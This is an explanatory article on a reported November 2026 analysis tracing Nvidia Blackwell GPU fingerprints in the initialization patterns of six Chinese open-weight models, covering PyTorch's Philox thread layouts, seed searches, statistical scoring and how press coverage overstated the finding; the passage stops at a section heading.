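# Will DePue's November 2026 Finding of Nvidia Blackwell Fingerprints in Chinese Open-Weight Models

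## What DePue reported, and the background

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* through Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit that he leads. DePue examined the files that Chinese companies release with their AI models. In six models he found numerical patterns that match Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia AI processors. The six, all released between April and November 2026, are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro from Moonshot AI, MiniMax-M3 from MiniMax, and Ling-3.1-flash from Ant Group. Exporting the Blackwell chips in question to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one. Older models from the same four companies match Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell.

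The patterns date from when a model's developers set its starting values, before any training. DePue infers from them which type of chip produced those values. He writes that the match "supports, without proving," the further inference that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. His findings do not establish, he says, where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. He names one other possible source of the patterns, specially configured chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, which the US also restricts. He rules that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The most cautious reading of the finding is that four Chinese companies had access to Blackwell chips for at least as long as it takes to set up a model.

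DePue is the only named author, though he writes as "we" throughout. The description of Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit he leads comes from the news site TechCrunch, as cited by Owen (2026) in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, an explainer on the technology blog Pickuma. DePue's former employer, OpenAI, competes with the four companies. In February 2026, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that one of them, DeepSeek, was using OpenAI's models to train its own, as the Alliance for American Manufacturing recounted. DePue's connection to OpenAI matters less because the finding rests on files that anyone can download, and he has posted his checking code and samples of the data on the code-sharing site GitHub. Still, four days after publication nobody had independently confirmed all of his conclusions, according to Antipov (2026) in *Шесть нейросетей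 выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* ("Six neural networks gave away a secret their developers preferred not to disclose"), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

The report has apparently circulated in more than one version. Owen, who retrieved it on 14 November, gives a shorter title, and Antipov relays higher estimates of the number of chips than another copy gives. As a result, the press does not always quote the same figures from it.

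### Weights, seeds and processors

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training is the long process of repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an app or a paid connection. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Bommasani, Nrusimha and colleagues describe the most capable open-weight models as growing steadily more powerful and more widely adopted.

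Chinese developers have favoured open release for several years. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, traces the background to late 2022, when the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. As Chinese labs hurried to develop their own models, many at first built on open models from the American company Meta, and open-weight models soon became prominent. DePue's work depended on open release, because he used no leaked documents or insiders, and outsiders cannot examine weights that stay on a company's servers.

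Training adjusts existing numbers, so software must first give every weight a starting value, a step called initialization. Units that started with identical weights would all receive the same corrections and never learn different things, so engineers fill the weights with small random numbers.

The numbers are pseudorandom, meaning that an algorithm computes them and they only look random. The algorithm starts from a single number, the seed, and produces the same sequence every time it runs with the same seed and settings. This lets engineers repeat an experiment from the same starting point. PyTorch, a popular software framework for building AI models, uses an algorithm called Philox to generate these numbers on graphics processors.

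A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's GPUs were first made for drawing 3D scenes in video games, as China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explains, and the same ability to process vast quantities of data later made them the standard equipment for AI. The large Nvidia GPUs discussed here each contain well over a hundred processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The chip divides a task into many smaller pieces of work called threads, which run in parallel on the SMs.

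At initialization, the GPU splits the job of filling a block of weights with random numbers among its threads. For a large block, PyTorch sets the number of threads in proportion to the number of SMs. Two chips with different SM counts, given the same seed, will therefore produce the same random numbers but arrange them in different orders, or layouts. Training overwrites most of these starting values, but traces of them remain in the released weights. DePue uses these traces, the fingerprint, to infer the layout and from it the type of chip.

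### Nvidia's chip generations and the US licence rules

The chips that matter for the finding belong to two generations.

| Generation | Chips | SMs per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H800 | 132 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 148 |
| Blackwell | GB200, GB300 | 152 |

The H100 figure is for the SXM version, which is used in large servers. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and products whose names begin with "GB" combine Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia CPU. Because the chips in each row have the same SM count, this method can't distinguish an H800 from an H200, or a B200 from a B300. DeepSeek and Moonshot have disclosed that they used H800s for earlier models.

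In 2026 all four Blackwell chips in the table needed a US licence for export to China, and US policy was to refuse it. An official told Reuters in February that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" (quoted by the Alliance for American Manufacturing). The H200 had also been under export controls (Fortune, 2025) until the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. The US government takes 25% of the sales under the looser rules. According to China Money Network, US conditions have complicated shipments, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy.

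The name Blackwell also covers Nvidia workstation graphics cards, which are not in the table. Chinese companies have been buying these cards in bulk. International Business Times' *US Chip Curbs Can't Shake China's Appetite For Nvidia* (2026) describes the software company Weimob buying 5,000, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordering more than $35 billion worth in October. It is therefore too broad to say that China cannot get Blackwell chips. DePue attributes his six fingerprints to the data-centre chips in the table, and the AMD configuration is the only alternative he has identified.

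### Earlier allegations

Chinese AI labs were suspected of using banned Nvidia chips before DePue's report. In December 2025, The Information reported in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips, and that smugglers had dismantled the equipment abroad and brought it into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". In February 2026, according to The Decoder, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell. That summer, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

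These claims rested on unnamed sources or on intelligence, and none came with technical evidence that an outsider could examine. Anyone with the downloaded weights and enough computing power can test DePue's claim by repeating his search. His claim also covers MiniMax and Ant Group, which he doesn't mention when he lists the earlier allegations in his summary, though he does mention DeepSeek and Moonshot.

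### How the story spread

The report appeared on a day when Nvidia's dealings with China were already front-page news. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, resigned that Thursday, according to *Chinese AI Firms Scramble for Nvidia Chips After Huang Exit* (Wright, 2026). He had admitted to an affair, reportedly with an executive of a Singapore-based company that the US suspects of smuggling AI chips into China. He was back in his post by 4 December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Several journalists covered the report as part of the wider story about Nvidia and China.

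DePue himself used the strongest wording when he announced the result on X, claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies "have built their newest models" on Blackwell chips. The next day, PC Format (2026) reproduced the post for Polish readers in *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* and presented the method as a way to identify the hardware on which a model was trained. One section of the article is headed "Proof? Unfortunately, only circumstantial evidence".

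TechCrunch covered the story on 13 November under the headline *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models — uh-oh, Jensen!* "Behind" could cover initialization, but as Owen points out, TechCrunch wrote in the article that the companies had trained the models on the restricted chips.

Other outlets put "trained" in their headlines. On the same day, the San Francisco news site SFist ran Barmann's *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Barmann quotes DePue's "supports, without proving" in full, but wrongly writes that the companies only began training on Nvidia's GPUs in the last six months. The Hopper chips behind their earlier models are Nvidia GPUs too. He also suggests that the finding points to illegal access through Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Huang affair, but the fingerprints don't support that link. A day later, Tom's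 Hardware published *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* on banned chips. Its headline does include "allege", and the article calls the arrival of Blackwell chips in China, "whether physically or virtually", an open secret in the industry.

Owen describes the mismatch as a disagreement between TechCrunch, which wrote "trained", and DePue, who claimed only initialization. This is rather generous to DePue. He distinguishes the two in his summary, and his main table has a column for the "chip the model was started on". But he opens his list of main findings by saying that six models "read as Blackwell-trained", and then says that Chinese labs "started training on Blackwell relatively recently". A reporter who skimmed the findings and skipped the caveats would have concluded in good faith that the models were "trained on" Blackwell.

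Setting a model's starting values takes a tiny fraction of the two to three months that DePue assumes for most of the training runs. A company could do this step on one set of machines and train the model on another, as Antipov explains, and the fingerprint would look the same as if it had used one set for both.

As the story spread, some headlines shifted from which chips the models were trained on to where those chips were, which DePue had expressly left open. Benchmark.pl's *Zakazane chipy NVIDII trafiły do Chin* (2026) asked whether banned Nvidia chips had reached China. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) continued with "How Did They Get There?", although its summary mentions overseas data centres as a possible answer. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, and use them remotely without importing any.

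Officials were already paying attention to that route. On 16 November the US Department of Commerce announced rules to close what Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, calls the "remote access loophole". The announcement came four days after DePue's report, but the report can hardly have prompted it, because Wright had described the department as changing course on the day DePue published.

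## How a chip leaves a trace in a model's starting values

The type of chip affects a model's starting values only because of how PyTorch divides the work of writing them. PyTorch's developers chose the arrangement that filled GPU memory with random numbers fastest in their tests, and it unintentionally leaves a fingerprint because it depends on how many SMs the chip has.

### One seed, many threads

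Many random-number generators calculate each number from the one before it. That would be slow on a GPU, where hundreds of thousands of threads would have to wait their turn. Philox mixes a key and a counter in ten rounds of arithmetic to produce four random numbers. Software can get numbers from anywhere in the sequence by setting the counter and running the calculation once, so the threads don't have to wait for each other.

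PyTorch uses the seed as the key. The counter combines the thread's number with a count of the steps it has taken. Threads 5 and 6 do the same calculation with the same key but different counters, and their results look unrelated. In effect, each thread has its own stream, a practically endless list of random numbers that depends only on the seed and the thread's number. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, a 2026 article on a software company's news page, identifies the code library as cuRAND, Nvidia's library for generating random numbers on its chips.

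A fixed formula then converts Philox's output into a number from the distribution the model's developers chose, typically a bell curve centred on zero, and scales it to the spread they set. An H100 and a B200 that start from the same seed, thread number and step produce the same value. The streams are therefore the same on all the Nvidia chips in question, but a bigger chip runs more of them at once. Nvidia and AMD chips can differ very slightly in the formula's arithmetic, which matters for the AMD alternative.

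### Where each number lands

It helps to picture the streams as a table, with a column for each thread and a row for each draw. PyTorch copies this table into the block of weights one row at a time. It writes the first draw of every thread, then the second draw of every thread, and so on until the block is full. With three threads, A, B and C, a block of eight weights would look like this:

```
A1 B1 C1 A2 B2 C2 A3 B3
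```

With a fourth thread, D, and the same seed, it would look like this:

```
A1 B1 C1 D1 A2 B2 C2 D2
```

The first three weights are the same in both blocks, and all the others differ. On a real chip, each row of the table is several hundred thousand entries wide, but PyTorch fills the block the same way.

Let S be the number of SMs, T the number of threads and p a position in the block. PyTorch counts positions, threads and draws from zero. For a large block, the rule is:

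```
T      = 2,048 × S
thread = p mod T
draw   = floor(p / T)
```

"p mod T" means the remainder after dividing p by T, and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Each thread writes to positions T apart. Thread 0, for example, fills positions 0, T, 2T and so on.

The first line of the rule, which Owen relays from DePue's report, is 2,048 threads per SM for a large enough initialization. The code in *rng_prims.py*, a file in PyTorch 2.6, matches this. It starts threads in groups of 256. To get the number of groups per SM, it divides the maximum number of threads an SM can hold by 256, then it multiplies the result by the number of SMs. An SM on the Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips holds up to 2,048 threads, or eight groups, so a Hopper chip with 132 SMs gets 8 × 132 = 1,056 groups, or 270,336 threads.

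The code also has an upper limit that the simple rule leaves out. PyTorch never starts more groups than it needs to give each weight its own thread. For a block of N weights, the full formula on these chips is:

```
T = 256 × min(8 × S, ceil(N / 256))
```

where "ceil" means rounding up. Once a block has more than 2,048 × S weights, the first term is the smaller one and the simple rule holds. For smaller blocks the number of SMs drops out of the formula altogether.

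The other two lines of the rule, which match positions to threads and draws, can be checked against an unrelated source. Modular, which makes tools for programming AI chips, wrote a function meant to return the same random numbers as PyTorch. Its documentation page, *random_normal*, gives the same two operations, a remainder to find the thread and a whole-number division to find the draw. Modular promises results bit-for-bit identical to PyTorch's for blocks of up to four numbers per thread, or "≈ 1.2M elements on B200". The B200 has 303,104 threads, and four times that is 1,212,416. With a Hopper chip's thread count, the limit would have been about 1.1 million. Modular had a practical reason to get this right, since a mistake would have made its function return the wrong numbers.

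DePue also tried the rule on physical chips. According to Antipov, standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced most of the starting values he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 could not reproduce them.

Two details matter for anyone repeating the calculation. Philox produces four numbers at a time, so a thread takes one step of the generator for every four rounds of writing, though this doesn't change where the numbers go. If a block is too large for 32-bit addresses, PyTorch splits it into parts and fills them one after another, so p is measured from the start of each part.

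### The millionth position

The table shows the thread count for each set of chips, and which thread fills position 1,000,000 of a large block.

| Chips | SMs | Threads | What fills position 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | thread 188,992, fourth draw |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | thread 90,688, fourth draw |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | thread 66,112, fourth draw |

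On a Hopper chip, three complete rounds of writing fill the first 811,008 positions (3 × 270,336). Position 1,000,000 is 188,992 positions further on, so thread 188,992 fills it with its fourth draw. On the Blackwell chips, a different thread fills that position, also with its fourth draw, so the number there is different.

The B200 and GB200 write the number that the Hopper chip put there at a later position. It is thread 188,992's fourth draw, which lands at position 1,098,304 on a B200 and 1,122,880 on a GB200. The gap widens with each round of writing. Between Hopper and the B200, it grows by 32,768 positions per round, the difference between their thread counts.

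PyTorch normally stores a block of weights row by row. In a block with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the first round of writing covers exactly 66 rows on a Hopper chip, 74 on a B200 and 76 on a GB200. The number that starts row 67 on Hopper therefore starts row 75 on a B200 and row 77 on a GB200. After the second round, the gap between Hopper and the B200 grows from eight rows to sixteen.

The right seed with the wrong thread count produces mostly the right numbers, but in the wrong positions. Emergent's summary omits the "mostly", but some numbers do differ, because a chip with more threads uses some streams that the smaller chip never starts and takes fewer draws from each stream they share. In a large block, about 89% (132 divided by 148) of the numbers that a Hopper chip writes also appear somewhere in the B200's version. The other 11% come from later draws, which the B200 doesn't reach.

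### Where the layouts agree

DePue's report illustrates the effect with an example that Owen retells. A team of writers takes turns filling a row of boxes, and each writer has a fixed list of numbers. Writer 1 fills boxes 1, 49 and 97 in a team of 48, but boxes 1, 41 and 81 in a team of 40. Only 6 percent of the values stay in the same place when the team size changes between the two.

That share depends on the length of the row. Two layouts agree at a position only if the same thread fills it with the same draw. Suppose thread j fills position p with draw k on both chips, one with T₁ threads and the other with T₂. Then

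```
p = j + k × T₁ = j + k × T₂
```

Since T₁ and T₂ differ, k must be zero. The layouts therefore agree only on first draws, up to the smaller of the two thread counts. In the example with the writers, only the first 40 boxes match. If they make up 6 percent of the row, to the nearest percent, the row has between 616 and 727 boxes. In a longer row, the matching share would be smaller.

On the real chips, the Hopper and Blackwell layouts match for the first 270,336 positions of a block, and the two Blackwell layouts match for the first 303,104. A block that ends before two layouts diverge is the same whichever of the two chips filled it. In large language models, many small blocks, such as a list of a few thousand weights, are too short to show which chip filled them, but few large blocks are. A block of 520 by 520 weights is just long enough to distinguish Hopper from Blackwell. In the block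 of 4,096 by 4,096, the Hopper and Blackwell layouts match in only 1.6% of positions.

After the opening values that the layouts share, a slightly wrong thread count matches no better than a very wrong one. Neighbouring random numbers are unrelated, so shifting them by one position spoils the match as thoroughly as shifting them by a million. One extra SM would add 2,048 threads and displace everything after the first round. The B200 and the GB200 differ by only four SMs, but in a large enough block their layouts are as easy to tell apart as those of Hopper and Blackwell.

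The chip can affect small blocks indirectly, through the order in which PyTorch fills a model. After each block, PyTorch moves the counters forward so that the next block receives fresh numbers. How far it moves them depends on the thread count. By the formula in PyTorch, the number of Philox steps is:

```
steps = floor((N − 1) / (4 × T)) + 1
```

Filling a block of 100 million weights uses 93 steps on Hopper, 83 on a B200 and 81 on a GB200. If PyTorch then fills a small block with the same generator, that block starts from a different point in the streams on each chip, so its numbers will differ even though its layout is the same. To learn anything about the chip from this, an analyst would need to know which blocks the company's code had already filled and in what order.

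Splitting a large block among several GPUs, which companies often do because a frontier model doesn't fit on one, can also remove the trace. If each GPU fills its own piece, positions are counted from the start of that piece, so the layout depends on the chip only if the piece itself exceeds the limit. A block of two million weights is large enough on a single GPU, but dividing it equally among eight gives each GPU 250,000 weights, which is too few to distinguish any of the chips in the table.

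### From thread count to chip

DePue recovers a thread count from a model. Dividing it by 2,048 gives the number of SMs, which can be matched to a chip by looking up which products have that many.

The only chip properties PyTorch uses to set the thread count are the number of SMs and the number of threads each SM can hold. Memory, clock speed and the speed of the links between chips do not affect it. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and the H800 is an H100 with slower links to other chips, so all three leave the same layout. The B300 likewise has more memory than the B200 but the same 148 SMs.

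The same arithmetic rules out some natural explanations. An unusual Hopper chip can't account for a reading of 148 or 152, because even the complete Hopper design has only 144 SMs. The Blackwell workstation cards that Chinese companies buy in bulk don't fit either, because an SM on those cards holds at most 1,536 threads, and neither 303,104 nor 311,296 is a multiple of 1,536. This matters because those cards would have been the simplest innocent explanation for a Blackwell fingerprint. AMD's MI300X remains a possible source because its users can configure it to produce either Blackwell layout.

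However, the match is between a layout and a public rule, so any computer can calculate the layout a B200 would have produced. This makes it possible to search for layouts, but it also means that inferring the chip from the layout assumes the company used PyTorch in the ordinary way and didn't deliberately imitate another chip's layout. Nobody has suggested why four companies would have wanted their models to look as if they came from chips they weren't supposed to have.

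### Starting values without a trace

Many starting values never had a layout that depended on the chip. Developers set some weights to a constant, often zero or one, so these contain no random numbers. Others may come from a CPU, the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. According to an error message in PyTorch, only devices using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, use Philox, and a version for CPUs is under discussion. If a company sets the starting values on a CPU and then copies them to its GPUs, the values don't reflect any GPU's thread count, even if the company trains the model entirely on Blackwell.

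A company can also replace PyTorch's routine with one that ignores threads. Philox would work just as well with each weight's position in its counter instead of the thread number. Every chip would then write the same number in the same place, so the layout would contain no information about the hardware. JAX, Google's framework for building AI models, does roughly this by default, deriving its random numbers from the seed and the position.

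Other frameworks can divide the work among threads differently, even on the same GPU. DePue's search covers the layouts that PyTorch produces, so it could miss a trace left by another framework. To look for one, an analyst would first have to work out that framework's equivalent of the thread rule.

As Antipov notes, the absence of a fingerprint doesn't show what hardware a company used afterwards. A search may also fail because the surviving traces are too faint to read.

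## Recovering the trace from a trained model

Before a company releases a model, training adjusts most of its weights many thousands of times. Knowing where PyTorch put each random number at the start helps only if an analyst can still recognize some of those numbers in the released model. DePue found them in a few rows of weights that training never changed, and in the trained weights, which still very slightly resemble their starting values.

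### Rows that training never touched

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special markers. Its vocabulary table has a row of weights, usually several thousand numbers, for each token. When a token appears in the training text, training adjusts that token's row. If a token never appears, its row keeps the initial values PyTorch gave it.

Most vocabularies contain some tokens like this. Developers reserve spare entries for markers they may add later, and they often round the size of the table up to a number that suits the hardware. *lecore-deepseek-v4-flash-hrr*, a page by the developer staccs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 64 unused rows, numbered 128000 to 128063, in a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 0731. If the table has 4,096 columns, row 128,000 begins more than 524 million positions into the block, far beyond the opening positions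 where the Hopper and Blackwell layouts agree.

An analyst can often find the untouched rows before knowing the seed. These rows contain random numbers with the same spread, so their overall sizes are nearly equal, while the rows of trained tokens vary much more in size.

This applies to the table that converts input tokens into vectors. Models also use a table to choose the next token, and training changes that table's rows for unused tokens because it keeps lowering their probability. If the developers use one table for both purposes, its rows for unused tokens change too.

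Even in the input table, the rows may change. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each training step, whether or not its token appeared. This makes the numbers smaller but keeps their pattern. Companies also often round weights before release to save space. Neither changed the rows much in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DePue regenerated 469 of them on a B300, and according to Antipov, 461 had a correlation above 0.99 with the released rows and 445 were identical to the last bit. Ordinary weight decay over a long training run would have changed those bits, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have applied it to these rows.

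### What remains in the other weights

The rest of the weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, as Owen quotes him. This is possible because training adds corrections to a starting value and never simply replaces it. Ignoring rounding, a released weight is:

```
w = a × w₀ + c
```

Here w₀ is the starting value, a is the fraction of it that remains after weight decay, and c is the combined effect of the corrections. The corrections depend on the training text and the rest of the model, so they are largely unrelated to the random number that PyTorch put in that position. As c grows and a shrinks, w resembles w₀ less.

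Suppose weight decay removes 0.002% of each weight per step. Then 13.5% of the starting value remains after 100,000 steps and 0.7% after 250,000. If the corrections have about the same spread as the original random numbers, the correlation between released weights and starting values is about 0.13 in the shorter run and 0.007 in the longer one. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly. It doesn't depend on their overall size, so the analyst doesn't need to know how much the weights have shrunk.

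A correlation of 0.007 is far too weak to detect in a thousand weights, but it becomes measurable across the billions of weights in a large language model.

Other researchers have found that a language model's initial weights have a lasting effect, though they mostly studied how the models behave. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on identical data produced distinguishable text when only their initial weights differed. The influence of those weights was strong early in training and then gradually declined. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that the seed's fingerprint survived training in models built like Alibaba's Qwen, and that further training on other text did not hide it. These results make DePue's claim more plausible, but they don't show that individual weights in a frontier model still correlate with their starting values. The statistical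 task was also easier in these studies. *Transformers Are Born Biased* counts a trained model and its initial version as matched if chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. That test is reasonable for one pair of models, but in a search through 6 trillion possibilities, about 60 billion wrong answers would pass it.

### Searching through seeds and layouts

DePue knew neither the seed nor the thread count of the models he examined, so he had to try many combinations. In outline, the procedure that Owen describes looks like this:

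```
for each seed and each thread count T:
    regenerate the starting values at the chosen positions
    score their agreement with the released weights
keep the combination with the highest score
test it, unchanged, on weights left out of the search
```

Philox can calculate any number in its sequence directly, so the program doesn't have to rebuild the whole model for every guess. It does need the counter's value from when PyTorch began filling the block. The vocabulary table also helps here, because PyTorch fills it first in many models.

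The seed and the thread count both have to be right, or almost nothing matches. *Break Step* (2026) reports a similar experiment, but with the random draws that language models use in choosing words. The experiment rebuilt those draws for two small models from the seed, 42, and the rebuilt draws predicted 98% of the tokens the models had written. For tokens that the model had not ranked first, they were right at least 97% of the time. Draws from another seed, or from the correct seed but one step out of place, were right only 4% of the time for these tokens.

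DePue searched more than 6 trillion combinations, according to his post on X, quoted in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) on the cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin. That would be enough, for example, to try all 4.3 billion or so 32-bit seeds with 1,400 different layouts. But PyTorch also accepts 64-bit seeds, and no search could cover all of the roughly 18 quintillion possibilities. The method depends on engineers' habit of choosing short seeds such as 42 or 1234. If a company picked its seed at random from the full range, a search of this size would almost certainly miss it, whatever chip the company used.

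### How to score a match

If an analyst compares released weights with random numbers that have nothing to do with them, the correlation will be close to zero but rarely exactly zero. For n weights, the standard deviation of these chance correlations is about 1/√n. It shrinks as n grows because accidental agreements and disagreements cancel out more completely. Dividing the observed correlation r by this standard deviation gives the score in sigma:

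```
score = r ÷ (1/√n) = r × √n
```

A correlation of 0.005 over 100 million trained weights gives 0.005 × √100,000,000, or 50 sigma. A single untouched row of 4,096 weights can be stronger evidence, because a correlation of 0.99 over that row gives 63 sigma.

The next table shows how many weights an analyst needs to reach 8 sigma and 49 sigma. DePue gives 8 sigma as about the best score to expect from luck, and 49 sigma is the lowest of the six models' top scores.

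| Correlation with starting values | Weights needed for 8 sigma | Weights needed for 49 sigma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 66 | 2,450 |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 240,100 |
| 0.01 | 640,000 | 24 million |
| 0.005 | 2.56 million | 96 million |

Finding the seed and thread count takes much less computation in untouched rows, where a model has them. With a correlation of 0.99, the program needs to regenerate only a few dozen numbers per guess to identify the right one. At 0.005, it needs about 40,000 times as many for each of trillions of guesses. After finding the seed and thread count in the untouched rows, the program can check them on the trained weights.

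Emergent describes the analysis as comparing "thousands of values" across untouched and trained weights. The search may have used that few, but some of the scoring must have used more, because five thousand trained weights with a correlation of 0.005 would score only about 0.35 sigma, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Trained weights are full of patterns, but these shouldn't produce a high score by accident, because the formula only requires the regenerated numbers to be random. Philox, which generates them, passes the standard statistical tests for random-number generators. When the starting values are drawn from a bell curve, the score for unrelated numbers also follows a bell curve, however orderly the weights are.

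### The best of 6 trillion guesses

A wrong guess has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of scoring above 5 sigma by luck. Among 6 trillion wrong guesses, about 1.7 million would score that high, which makes the threshold physicists accept for a new particle worthless here.

What matters is how high the luckiest wrong guess is likely to score. The chance that one guess exceeds a score of t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). With N guesses, the top score should be near the point where one guess is expected to exceed it:

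```
N × e^(−t²/2) = 1
t = √(2 × ln N)
```

For N = 6 trillion, ln N is 29.4 and t is about 7.7. The formula leaves out a small correction, and a more exact calculation gives about 7.4, so DePue's figure of 8 is slightly cautious. The top score rises very slowly with the number of combinations tried. With a thousand times as many, the formula would give 8.5.

According to Unemployment Labs, the top scores for the six models lie between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and no individual test in the report scores below 20. By the same formula, an analyst would need about 10⁸⁷ guesses to expect a 20-sigma score by luck, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The chance that at least one of 6 trillion guesses reaches 20 sigma is at most 6 trillion times the chance for a single guess, or about 10⁻⁷⁶. This limit holds even though the guesses overlap, for instance because different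 layouts share their opening values.

A score depends on how much of the starting pattern survives and on how many weights the analyst compares. At the same correlation, comparing four times as many weights doubles the score. A score of 1,385 therefore doesn't make a chip identification 28 times as certain as a score of 49 does.

Since a correlation can't exceed 1, a score of 1,385 needs at least 1,385², or about 1.92 million, weights. The 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash would contain almost exactly that many if each had 4,096 weights, so the highest score may well come from those rows. Even the 13 surviving rows that Antipov counts in Kimi K3 would be enough for more than 200 sigma if each had at least 4,000 weights and they survived almost perfectly.

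### Where the match peaks

A high score shows that one combination fits, but seeing how poorly the others fit is also useful. DePue's report charts the correlation at different SM counts for three models. According to Jones's description of the chart, the correlation peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

A slightly wrong thread count matches no better than a very wrong one, so each peak should be a single spike for weights far into a block. The score at 147 or 149 SMs should be as low as at 100.

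The chart also makes it less likely that a programming error produced the correlations by making unrelated numbers look similar. Such an error would probably raise the correlation at many SM counts, or favour the same count in every model. It would be much less likely to produce three different peaks, each at the SM count of a real data-centre chip. The DeepSeek-V3 peak is particularly useful because it can be checked against DeepSeek's statement that it trained the model on H800s, which have 132 SMs.

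The three peaks also make it less likely that the thread rule is wrong. If PyTorch had arranged the numbers differently, the program would have regenerated the wrong layouts, and there would have been no reason for any of them to match. Most mistakes in the recipe hide a real match. Jones cites PyTorch's documentation, which warns that the same seed may give different results across software versions, or between a CPU and a GPU. An analyst who overlooked such a difference would most likely find no match.

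### Testing on weights left out of the search

The highest-scoring of 6 trillion guesses will look impressive even if it is wrong, because the program selected it for its high score. The usual remedy is to keep some weights out of the search. Once the program has chosen a seed and a thread count, the analyst uses them unchanged to regenerate the starting values for the held-out weights, then scores the result.

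Suppose that none of the 6 trillion combinations is right, and the highest-scoring one reaches 7.7 sigma by chance. Its chance match to the weights used in the search gives it no advantage on other weights, so its score on the held-out weights should be about zero, with roughly a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 3 sigma. The right combination produced the starting values in both groups of weights, so if it scores 50 sigma on 100 million weights, it should score about 50 sigma on another 100 million where the traces are equally strong.

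The held-out test tries one combination once, so the analyst doesn't have to allow for the trillions of other guesses in the search.

At 20 sigma or more, DePue could have relied on the allowance for 6 trillion guesses alone, but that allowance counts only the combinations his program tried. Analysts also choose which models to examine, which rows look untouched and which version of the PyTorch routine to assume, and each choice gives another opportunity for a match to arise by chance. The held-out test also covers those choices, provided the analyst made them before looking at the held-out weights.

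An analyst could still spoil the test by adjusting the combination after a poor result, or by trying several groups of held-out weights and reporting only the best. Owen says DePue tested the chosen combination without adjusting it. Even if DePue had tried a hundred groups and reported only the best, chance alone would probably have produced a score of no more than about 3 sigma.

### What the score leaves open

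The scores practically rule out coincidence. If DePue calculated them correctly, the weights of these models started as the numbers that his seeds and thread counts produce. DePue called his evidence "conclusive" in an X post that PC Format reproduced, and that description is fair for this part of his claim.

The score is much weaker evidence about the chip, because it measures agreement with a layout. A thread count of 303,104 fits a B200, which has 148 SMs that each hold 2,048 threads. It would equally fit a processor with 296 cores that each held 1,024 threads, or software set to use that many threads on any machine. All three would leave the same numbers in the same places and get the same score. Going from 49 sigma to 1,385 doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the held-out test, because the held-out weights would have the same layout too. To choose between them, an analyst needs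 to know which chips exist, how their owners can configure them and how companies normally use PyTorch.

Sigma also doesn't account for errors in the code. The calculation assumes that the program compares released weights with independently generated numbers. If a mistake led it to compare some of the released weights with copies of themselves, it would report a nearly perfect correlation and an enormous score. The held-out test might not catch this, because the same faulty code would probably run on the held-out weights too. Counting the same rows twice would inflate a genuine score by about 40%, but that would hardly matter at 49 sigma.

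Other people can partly check for such errors. DePue's public repository contains scripts and selected rows of weights for five models, but one is the older DeepSeek-V3, so the repository can cover at most four of the six models with Blackwell fingerprints. Jones points out that releasing code for readers to rerun is not the same as independent replication. Anyone who runs DePue's scripts on DePue's samples will repeat any mistakes in them. A stronger check would be to download the weights from the companies' own pages and write a new program to regenerate the starting values from the seeds DePue found. This would be far easier than the original search, because the checker would have only one combination to test for each model.

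## Tests against known answers and the AMD alternative

A high score links a model to a layout. To link the layout to a chip, DePue compared his readings with the hardware that developers had disclosed and ran PyTorch on physical chips. He also tested an AMD processor that can produce the same layouts as Blackwell.

### Models with disclosed hardware

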